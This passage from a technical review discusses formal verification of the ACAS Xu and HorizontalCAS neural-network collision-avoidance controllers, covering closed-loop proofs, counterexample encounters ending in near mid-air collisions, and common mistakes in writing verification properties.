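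The first proofs assumed that the pilot responds at once. With a three-second delay, the loop reached many NMACs. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship, and the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder, so the network switches to advising a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. Each advisory suits the position at that moment, but the sequence can end in an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded even with the delay. A property of a single run of the network could not have expressed this rule, because it concerns a sequence of advisories.

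HorizontalCAS was harder to analyze. Even with fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, the analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only if both turned at exactly the expected rates. The model also assumed strong turns of 3.5 degrees per second, faster than the average of 3 used to build the table. Allowing the turn rates to vary slightly made an NMAC reachable. Networks retrained with a lower penalty for alerting tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often.

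Two further attempts failed. When both aircraft had the same speed, the approximation errors allowed the intruder to move gradually closer until it reached the ownship. When position estimates could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right regardless of the previous advisory, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals.

### The ACAS Xu networks from 8,000 feet

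HorizontalCAS has smaller networks than the ACAS Xu prototype. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the prototype itself in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They considered aircraft at the same altitude, which involves only the five networks for τ = 0.

In the model, the ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder flies straight at 600 feet per second. The ownship first detects the intruder at a distance of 8,000 feet. The analysis divides the circle of possible positions into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 ranges, giving 198,764 starting boxes. Each advisory takes effect one second after the measurement it is based on, to allow for computing time. The analysis also covers the time between advisories, so an intruder cannot pass through the NMAC zone undetected between two checks.

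Clavière and colleagues proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states after 12 days of computing. The figure was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% for other directions. The ten open-loop properties include two for an intruder straight ahead, but these results suggest that diagonal approaches need more attention. Clavière and colleagues propose that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state not proved safe.

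The remaining 9.7% are unproved, not unsafe, and no network could have met the property in all of them. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft meet after 8,000 / 1,300 ≈ 6.15 seconds. The first advisory takes effect after one second, leaving 5.15 seconds for the turn. By the earlier formula, a strong turn moves the ownship

½ · 700 · 0.0524 · 5.15² ≈ 486 feet

sideways in that time, which is still an NMAC. The choice of 8,000 feet as the detection distance made a complete proof impossible.

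### Working backwards from a collision

Most of the work in a forward analysis goes into encounters that were never dangerous. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead worked backwards from near mid-air collisions (NMACs) to check whether any encounter could lead to one.

They also had the system round the state to a grid before each run of the network, for example to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then gives the same advisory throughout each grid box, so running it once per box replaces querying a verifier. The method works for a network of any size or type.

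The assumptions favour the network. Sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system would face much harder conditions. A failure under these assumptions cannot be caused by a slow pilot or a noisy radar.

The search runs as follows:

1. Divide all possible NMACs into boxes. The coarsest grid gave 4 positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 vertical cases, or 1,267,200 boxes.
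2. For each box, undo one second of flight under the last advisory. This gives the exact set of states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every grid box in that set, once for each possible earlier advisory. Keep only the boxes where the network really does give the advisory that the search assumed.
4. Repeat from the boxes that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this NMAC. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.
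5. Replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If it no longer ends in an NMAC, make the grid finer and search again.

The last step makes the counterexamples reliable because the replay involves no rounding. The search usually found an NMAC in the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four of these NMACs in detail. The last column below is derived from the printed starting states using simple geometry and is not in the paper.

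| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Vertical situation | Duration | Final distance | If the ownship had flown straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | same altitude | 58 seconds | 309 feet | 493 feet at the closest point |
| 114 | 1,100 | same altitude | 61 seconds | 254 feet | 4,260 feet at the closest point |
| 964 | 1,198 | vertical separation lost after 75 seconds | 75 seconds | 498.5 feet | 56,000 feet apart when vertical separation is lost |
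| 111 | 390 | same altitude | about 159 seconds | under 500 feet | 75 feet at the closest point |

Bak and Tran point out that the system caused the NMAC in the second encounter. By this calculation, it also caused the NMAC in the third. Without any advisory, the aircraft in the third encounter would have passed each other long before they lost vertical separation, but the right turn brought the ownship alongside the intruder.

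Lack of time does not seem to have caused the first NMAC, although they suggest that a longer detection range might prevent it because the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range. A weak right turn for ten seconds, followed by straight flight, would have left about 1,080 feet between the aircraft. Instead, the network kept the ownship turning right for 56 seconds, until the ownship was flying almost parallel to the intruder and in its path.

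In the fourth encounter, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π, two values that represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input the likely cause. An engineer could now write an open-loop property requiring the same advisory at both values.

### One encounter, second by second

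In the second encounter, the intruder starts ten nautical miles behind the ownship and slightly to its left, flying almost ten times as fast. It heads 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's course, so it will cross well behind the ownship and overtake it on the right with plenty of room. The table gives the advisory at selected one-second steps. The last column, again calculated from the printed trace, shows how closely the aircraft would have passed if the ownship had flown straight from that step on.

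| Step | Advisory | Distance (feet) | Passing distance if straight from here (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC | 61,462 | 4,260 |
| 8 | weak right | 54,540 | 4,260 |
| 20 | weak right | 42,714 | 2,530 |
| 30 | weak right | 32,849 | 1,400 |
| 40 | weak right | 22,887 | 650 |
| 50 | weak right | 12,754 | 260 |
| 55 | strong right | 7,604 | 170 |
| 62 | (NMAC) | 254 | |

The network advises a weak right at step 8 and repeats it 46 times, turning the ownship across the intruder's path. It then advises four strong rights, two weak rights and a final strong right. Switching to COC at any step up to step 42, and keeping it for the rest of the encounter, would have prevented the NMAC.

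None of these advisories looks alarming by itself. In the first half-minute of the turn, each weak-right advisory reduces the passing distance by roughly 100 feet, while the intruder is still miles away. None of the ten open-loop properties covers any state in this encounter, so a network could satisfy all of them and still produce it. A good risk ratio would not rule out such an encounter either. The network's bias towards repeating its previous advisory may have kept the turn going. Katz and colleagues used that bias to explain why the failures of φ2 were acceptable.

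Random simulation rarely finds near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Bak and Tran ran 150 million encounters with aircraft at the same altitude, drawing the starting states evenly from the whole operating range, and saw about 11 NMACs per million. In another 150 million with changing altitude, they saw about seven in total. The fastest ownship in any simulated NMAC flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found NMACs at 882 and 964 feet per second.

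### The speeds at which safety was proved

Many of the NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with a faster ownship. They set its speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, allowed any intruder speed up to 1,200, and used a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The search checked 3.7 million boxes in 32 minutes and found no route to any NMAC. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, where refining the grid led to the encounter at 964 feet per second in the table above.

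The proof covers the system with rounding, and the original networks could still behave differently between grid points. The speeds are also impractical, since few unmanned aircraft can reach 1,000 feet per second (about 680 miles per hour).

Another gap is that the search tests for an NMAC only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the NMAC zone, which is 1,000 feet wide, between two tests. The range of permitted starting states reduces this risk. It includes the same encounter begun half a second earlier, which makes the crossing coincide with a test unless the shift changes an advisory or bends the path enough to matter. The proof doesn't rule out that exception, although Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarged sets could cover continuous time. HorizontalCAS doesn't have this gap, because its aircraft approach each other by at most 385 feet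 in a second and the proven separation is more than 1,000 feet.

The method also worked at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, where it took 61 seconds to prove the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe. So the networks are safe at these speeds if rounded, but they turn into the path of an intruder at a different pair of speeds.

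### Ten chosen encounters

One can also pick particular encounters and prove each one safe, instead of covering the whole range. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, wrote ten closed-loop properties for the five ACAS Xu networks with τ = 0. They chose the intruder's direction, speed and distance from a list of values, spreading their choices evenly over the range. They then used the law of sines to find an ownship speed and a relative heading that put the two aircraft on a collision course.

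| Property | Intruder's direction from the ownship | Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | Starting distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left abeam | 90° left | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 |
| 2. Intruder tail chase | behind | 463 | 900 | 43,736 |
| 3. Right gaining | 135° right | 100 | 200 | 43,736 |
| 4. Left gaining | 135° left | 205 | 600 | 43,736 |
| 5. Left closing | 45° left | 362 | 300 | 43,736 |
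| 6. Right abeam | 90° right | 609 | 750 | 43,736 |
| 7. Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 |
| 8. Right closing | 45° right | 636 | 450 | 43,736 |
| 9. Ownship tail chase | ahead | 497 | 60 | 43,736 |
| 10. Head-on | ahead | 600 | 600 | 120,000 |

In nine of the ten properties, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because airspace rules put aircraft flying in opposite directions at different altitudes. Each property fixes the speeds and headings and covers a box of starting positions for the ownship, extending 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forward and back.

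Choosing encounters on a collision course improves on the open-loop list, because all but the third property concern an encounter in which the system has a collision to prevent. In the third, with the printed speeds and heading, aircraft starting from the centre of the box would pass about 4,500 feet apart, and hardly any of the starting positions would lead to an NMAC even without an advisory.

Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten properties. On average, nnenum took under three minutes for each property and NNV took 39 hours. An earlier version of the work, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, reports that the researchers started each encounter later to reduce computation, and that they allowed uncertainty in only one direction in the second property because NNV otherwise ran out of memory.

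The second and tenth properties also show that these encounters can be sensitive to tiny numerical differences. When the intruder is exactly ahead or behind, turning left and turning right are about equally good, so these differences decide which way the ownship turns. In simulations of the second property from identical starting points, the ownship's positions in the two tools differed by up to about 1,100 feet, though both paths were safe.

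The same networks thus satisfy all ten properties and still lead to the NMACs that Bak and Tran found. The results are consistent because the proofs and the NMACs involve different conditions. The second property has an intruder directly behind at about twice the ownship's speed, while the traced NMAC has one slightly to the left at almost ten times the ownship's speed. The ten proofs also assume a new advisory every two seconds, an interval chosen to avoid both constant changes of direction and late responses, whereas ACAS Xu gives one every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that the properties are meant to challenge verification tools, not to cover the state space.

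### What someone still has to choose

A closed-loop property removes the need to decide which advisory is right in each state. It still requires four other choices, and the studies above differ on them.

| Work | Speeds in feet per second (ownship, intruder) | Where the encounter starts | When it ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200, 185 | edge of the sensing range, or any position with τ = 80 | never | proved |
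| Clavière and colleagues | 700, 600 | 8,000 feet apart | when the intruder leaves the 8,000-foot circle | 90.3% proved |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ten fixed pairs | ten boxes | after a set number of steps | all proved |
| Bak and Tran, full range | 100 to 1,200, 0 to 1,200 | beyond 60,760 feet | never | NMACs found |
| Bak and Tran, fast ownship | 1,000 to 1,200, 0 to 1,200 | beyond 60,760 feet | never | proved with rounding |

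**Starting states.** If the permitted starting states include some from which a collision is unavoidable, every network fails. If every encounter must start beyond 60,760 feet, the property leaves out an intruder that the sensors detect late or one that has just taken off. Julian and Kochenderfer calculated how late HorizontalCAS could begin to act and still be provably safe. The proof succeeded when the intruder first appeared outside a circle of radius 6,800 feet centred 4,800 feet ahead of the ownship, but failed for a circle of radius 6,000 feet centred 4,000 feet ahead. A calculation like this can be used to choose the set I instead of guessing it.

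**Intruder behaviour.** Nearly all the proofs assume an intruder that flies straight. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes eight closed-loop tests of increasing difficulty. One million simulations with all the variables free gave eight NMACs when the intruder flew straight, and between 411 and 599 when it held a constant turn, depending on the turn. No network could pass a test that allowed every possible turn, because a faster intruder could chase the ownship down. Sheikhi and Bak thought even their hardest test with a straight-flying intruder was beyond the verification tools of the time.

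One compromise is to limit the probability of an NMAC instead of forbidding NMACs entirely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* proves an upper bound of 0.0605 under its own model of how the aircraft move. This bound is far above the rate of roughly one in 10,000 in simulations of the ACAS Xu prototypes, although the two models of traffic differ.

Many verification tools can follow an encounter only for a limited time. Teuber and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees last for seconds, while a safety-critical system may run for hours. A 60-second limit would have missed three of the four printed near mid-air collisions, one of which took more than two and a half minutes to develop.

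The time horizon can greatly change what a property means. One example is the VerticalCAS test in a yearly competition for closed-loop verification, which is separate from the open-loop competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which is unchanged from 2025. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending, with 25 seconds left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The property requires the ownship to stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next ten seconds.

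One of the tools, CORA, took less than a quarter of a second to prove or disprove each version of the property. If the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the property held for descents at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and failed at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot chose the worst acceleration, it held only at 19.5. But the test ends after ten seconds, when the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so no NMAC is possible during it. A failure shows only that the ownship came close to the intruder's altitude in those ten seconds, and the aircraft may not be separated when they meet even if the property holds.

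Other recent work is improving the tools themselves. *Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, splits hard closed-loop problems into easier parts. In one of its benchmarks, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car that follows another car. An ACAS Xu network is three times as large, and a full analysis has to switch among 45 of them.

**Definition of a collision.** In the third printed encounter, the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, so the encounter would have counted as safe under a 498-foot limit. The vertical part of the definition leaves a larger gap. Bak and Tran consider two cases: aircraft that stay at the same altitude throughout, and aircraft that are within 500 feet of each other when they lose vertical separation. Neither case covers aircraft that reach the same altitude and come together five seconds later, although a slow climb can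 keep them within 100 feet vertically for much longer than five seconds.

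## Mistakes in writing properties down and how to catch them

Someone has to type every property into a file for the verifier. A mistake here is easy to miss because the verifier may still return a valid proof of the wrong property.

### From English to a solver's constraints

φ3 begins as a sentence: if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, COC does not have the lowest score. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* is a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, and it turns φ3 into constraints. The biggest change is to the numbers. The designers of the networks scaled every input before training, so the bounds in the file need the same scaling. The formulas in the third column below come from comparing the original bounds with the tutorial's scaled ones.

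| Input | Bounds in φ3 | Scaling | Bounds in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | (ρ − 19,791) / 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | θ / 2π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ | 3.10 to π radians | ψ / 2π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | (v_own − 650) / 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | (v_int − 600) / 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

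The numbers in φ1 are round in scaled units. Its odd distance of 55,947.691 feet becomes 0.6, and its speeds of 1,145 and 60 feet per second become 0.45 and −0.45. Katz and colleagues probably chose the scaled values first and converted them back, which would explain why φ1 concerns a supersonic ownship.

If an engineer mistakes the speeds in φ3 for knots and converts them to feet per second, the minimum of 980 becomes 1,654, which is above the networks' upper limit of 1,200. If the file also includes that upper limit, no input satisfies both bounds, so the verifier finds no counterexample and reports that the property holds. Mistaking the limits on θ for degrees instead of radians is a less obvious error. At 1,800 feet, it shrinks the region from 108 feet on either side of the ownship's nose to about 2 feet, so a proof covers very little of the intended region.

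Covering both sides of head-on takes two boxes, one near π and one near −π. An engineer who uses only one might write 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.10, which no number satisfies, or −3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.10, which covers every heading except head-on. The sign of ψ can also be reversed by mistake. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) describe ψ as the angle from the intruder's heading to the ownship's. Read literally, that reverses the sign used in *Reluplex*, although their formulas keep the original bounds.

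The solver's file identifies inputs and outputs only by position. The CAISAR tutorial introduces the two speeds first, but the network takes the distance first. It also lists strong left as the third advisory, while the third output in VeriVITAL's tutorial *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance* is weak right. Both lists are fine as descriptions, but an engineer who took positions from the wrong one would get a different property. Swapping only the two speeds would leave φ3 unchanged, because both have the same scaled bounds, so checking φ3 would not reveal the mistake. The same swap in φ1 would describe a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder.

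Small scaling errors are even harder to see. Applying the intruder's formula to the ownship's speed turns 980 feet per second into 0.317 instead of 0.3, so the region starts at 998 feet per second. Outputs are also scaled. The score limit of 1,500 in φ1 becomes 3.991 in the file, and leaving it at 1,500 would set a limit that practically any network could meet.

The output condition depends on whether the lowest or the highest score wins. If the lowest wins but an engineer assumes the highest does, she would write φ3 as "COC does not have the highest score". A network that wrongly advised COC throughout the region would then pass, because its COC score is the lowest, while a good network that ranked COC last would fail. Published work uses both conventions. Leino and colleagues let the highest score win and correctly reverse φ2 and φ3 to match. MathWorks multiplies the outputs by −1 and changes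 a verifier setting from "max" to "min" for the same reason.

The last step is negation, because the verifier searches for a violation. With y₀ as the score for COC, φ3 requires

y₀ > y₁ or y₀ > y₂ or y₀ > y₃ or y₀ > y₄

and the search is for an input where

y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

Negating the property reverses every inequality and changes every "or" to "and". Suppose the engineer forgets to do this and submits the first line. If the network advises COC everywhere in the region, which is the worst fault φ3 could expose, no input satisfies that line. The verifier returns UNSAT, and she misreads this as proof that the network is safe.

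Even careful authors can treat ties inconsistently. The CAISAR tutorial first writes φ3 with "greater than or equal to", so a network passes if COC shares the lowest score with another advisory. That network fails under the version in the tutorial's finished file. The right version depends on how the aircraft's software breaks ties.

### Slips in published work

φ6 covers distances up to 62,000 feet, although the networks' range ends at 60,760. The extra 1,240 feet do no harm if the property holds there, but a counterexample in that strip would describe an input that the network never receives. φ1 to φ3 have the opposite problem, since they leave some limits out. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the input region of φ2 is unbounded until someone cuts it to the network's range. Two tools that treat the range differently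 therefore check different properties under one name.

A recent description of φ2 differs from the original in a more important way. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a network is to satisfy a property when its inputs vary at random. It describes φ2 as requiring that COC not be the optimal action, and it calls an output unsafe when COC has the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, φ2 requires that COC not have the highest score, so it forbids COC only as the worst advisory. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) states that the benchmark uses the original properties and that the lowest output wins.

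Judging by the reported numbers, the slip is probably in the wording and not in the calculation. Li and colleagues find that N₁,₆, a network used when the system has not been alerting, gives a safe output with probability at least 0.98. A sensible network should nearly always advise COC for a slow intruder ten miles away, so under the printed wording that probability should be close to zero. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the original wording and estimates that between 0.45% and 5.22% of the region violates φ2 for five networks used after a weak left. Li and colleagues report unsafe probabilities of similar size, though for different networks and a different distribution of inputs.

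Those percentages also help in judging φ2 itself, because they show that COC is the worst advisory in a few percent of the region, while a verifier reports only that a counterexample exists.

### Specification languages

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, a property is a list of conditions on numbered inputs and outputs, with no units and no names such as "ownship speed". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that the writer also has to negate the property by hand. A robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, which few people will proofread.

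They argue that the field has concentrated on faster verifiers and neglected specification languages. An engineer should write a property once, in terms of the problem, and let software produce both the verifier's query and the network's training objective, much as a compiler produces machine code. Today people often write the two separately, and researchers have found mismatches between them even for simple robustness properties.

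They use the term *embedding gap* for the difference between the feet and advisories an engineer thinks in and the scaled numbers the network handles. The conversion between the two happens outside the network, so a proof about the network alone does not cover it.

Vehicle, one of the languages they discuss, narrows this gap. It has functions and quantifiers, so an engineer can define the scaling once, write the bounds in feet and radians, and begin the property with "for all". Its type checker rejects an input list of the wrong length before verification starts. Vehicle can also pass a proved property to Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, for use in a theorem about a larger system.

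CAISAR connects to more verifiers and can combine them. This helped with φ3 on N₁,₁, where the verifier Marabou timed out after ten minutes but nnenum proved the property. CAISAR also lets the engineer write that COC is *not* the minimum and handles the negation automatically. But the tutorial's bounds are still converted by hand and printed to more than sixty decimal places, and a reviewer would not recognise 1,500 feet in a number that begins −0.30353115609999997.

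The underlying file format is improving too. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers had implemented incompatible variants of version 1.0, which never had a formal syntax. Version 2.0 defines a formal syntax and a precise mathematical meaning for every query, and they checked its consistency in Agda. The file must now declare each network and the number and type of its inputs and outputs. The type matters because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, while aircraft software uses rounded ones. One query can also refer to several networks, or to several copies of the same one.

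There is a strong case for better specification languages when the mistake is mechanical, such as a missed negation, a wrong list length or a miscopied scaling formula. Several of the people making this case build such tools, but the failures they describe are real. However, no compiler can detect that someone typed 1,800 feet instead of 18,000, and the types these advocates describe record the length of an input list but don't distinguish feet from knots.

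### Properties with fewer numbers

Another way to avoid typing a wrong number is to use fewer of them. A *global* property covers a network's whole input range and usually compares two runs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how an ordinary verifier can check one:

1. A small helper network produces the two inputs to compare.
2. Two copies of the network under test process them.
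3. A second helper network combines the results into one number, which is negative exactly when the property fails.

The verifier treats all this as one large network and checks that its output is never negative. The helpers need no training because their builders can construct them exactly. For example, a ReLU unit can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

For mirror symmetry, the first helper would copy an encounter and reverse the signs of θ and ψ. The second would check that the left-turn scores from one run match the right-turn scores from the other within a tolerance, which is the only number anyone has to choose. If the previous advisory was a weak left, it becomes a weak right in the mirrored encounter, which selects a different network. The query then has to refer to more than one network, which VNN-LIB 2.0 added support for.

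Global properties can still be written incorrectly. The obvious form of global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to get the same advisory. Only a network that gives the same advisory for every input can satisfy this, because a chain of small steps connects every input to every other. Boetius and Leue avoid this problem by limiting how much the scores may change between nearby inputs, or by adding an output that marks inputs near a boundary between advisories.

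Their monotonicity formula also omits a condition. The intended property is that one output must not increase when one input, such as intruder speed, increases. The printed formula compares any two encounters in which the second intruder is at least as fast as the first, but it does not keep the other inputs equal. If two encounters have the same intruder speed but different distances, the condition applies in both directions, so their scores must be equal. The score therefore cannot depend on distance, and every useful collision-avoidance network would violate the formula. Giving both encounters the same values for the remaining inputs fixes this. The same omission is one possible explanation for the 50 counterexamples in the 2026 competition's monotonic set, and it is worth ruling out.

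### Testing the specification

Engineers can test a specification much as they test software. The easiest test checks for empty regions. An engineer removes the condition on the outputs and uses the verifier to search for an input in the region. If there is none, the property is meaningless because every network satisfies it. This test would catch the mistake with knots and the reversed range for θ in the property that Gopinath and colleagues printed.

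A second test is to check the properties against a network broken on purpose. For example, a network could always score strong right 0, COC 1 and the other advisories 2. It satisfies φ1 because the score for COC is below 1,500, φ2 because COC is not the worst advisory, and φ3 and φ4 because COC is not the best. The original list has no other properties for 40 of the 45 networks. An engineer could replace all 40 with this one, which always advises a strong right turn, and the verifier would report no violation. The list catches the substitution only for N₁,₁, N₁,₉, N₂,₉, N₃,₃ and N₄,₅, which each have a property of their own. Other useful broken networks include one that always advises COC and one that swaps left and right.

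The lookup table provides a third test, since a property that the table violates needs an explanation. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues checked the ten properties against the ACAS Xu tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). A binary decision diagram stores a yes-or-no function as a graph and keeps only one copy of repeated parts. Their diagrams give the same advisory as the table at every grid point, and a program can quickly check whether any state in a property's region has an advisory that violates the property.

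φ1, φ2, φ5 and φ7 each failed on at least one of the five tables, which differ in the previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the truth about the system lies in the tables or in what people expect of it. But the failures of φ5 and φ7 come from extending these properties to previous advisories that the original list left out. For the previous advisory that each one names, φ5 to φ10 all hold.

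The failures of φ1 and φ2 are harder to interpret. Both properties concern the *score* for COC, but the diagrams store only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they translated the two properties, which have identical results in all five tables, so they may have checked the same condition twice. The tables also differ from the one the networks approximate, with about 450 million states in total instead of 120 million. A property could therefore hold for a network and fail for these tables even if the proof is correct.

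A result of "valid" needs checking here as well. The tables have 41 distances, on average about 1,500 feet apart, and φ3 covers a range of only 300 feet. If no grid point falls inside its box, φ3 holds for the tables trivially. Boniol and colleagues do not report how many states each box contains. They also add a property of their own, for an intruder "approaching the ownship from behind at a lower speed", but an intruder that is behind and slower does not approach. The property's bounds describe an intruder that drops back or keeps pace, for which COC is an easy answer. The bounds also repeat the limit of 62,000 feet from φ6.

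### Properties that conflict

Each property on a list can be reasonable on its own even if no network can satisfy them all. Five advisories' scores can be ranked in only 120 ways (ignoring ties), so for each set of overlapping regions a program can check whether any ranking meets all the conditions. Comparing the bounds of the ten original properties by hand reveals no conflict.

Adding a property can create a contradiction. φ4 forbids COC in a set of encounters that includes an intruder exactly ahead on exactly the same heading. That encounter is its own mirror image, so if the previous advisory was also COC, a rule that mirrored encounters must get mirrored advisories allows only COC, because a left turn would also have to be a right turn. No network can satisfy both properties there. Requiring symmetrical scores instead of symmetrical advisories avoids the contradiction, since left and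 right can then tie.

A combination of properties can pass this check and still not be sensible. The competition's larger set applies φ3 to N₁,₉, where φ7 already forbids strong turns. Together they require a weak turn for an intruder straight ahead, even though COC would be the sensible advisory.

Conflicts become more serious when software enforces properties in flight. Leino and colleagues enforce them by adding a final layer to the network. For each input, the layer finds the properties that apply and looks for a ranking of the scores that satisfies all of them. If the network's scores break a property, the layer rearranges them, keeping the winning advisory wherever the properties allow it. This brought all 36 ACAS Xu networks that had violated a property into compliance and took about a quarter of a millisecond per run.

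The corrected networks also kept 100% accuracy on the test inputs, but the test treated the original networks' answers as correct, so the figure shows only that the top-ranked advisory never changed. In Leino and colleagues' example for φ2, the layer moves COC up from last place and leaves the same turn in first. A network can therefore go from "unsafe" to "safe" without changing any advisory. The reordered scores may still affect the aircraft, because ACAS Xu averages scores before it chooses an advisory.

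If no ranking satisfies all the properties, the layer outputs nothing. Leino and colleagues illustrate this with one rule for x ≤ 0.5 and an opposite rule for x ≥ 0.5, which clash only at 0.5. The same could happen if someone added a rule requiring COC from 9,400 feet outwards to the head-on property derived earlier, which requires a strong turn from 8,000 to 9,400 feet. A tracker that reports whole feet will sometimes report exactly 9,400, and the aircraft would then get no advisory during a head-on encounter. A verifier would have exposed the clash, since every network must fail one of the two properties, but an engineer who relied on the layer instead might not find it before the first flight.
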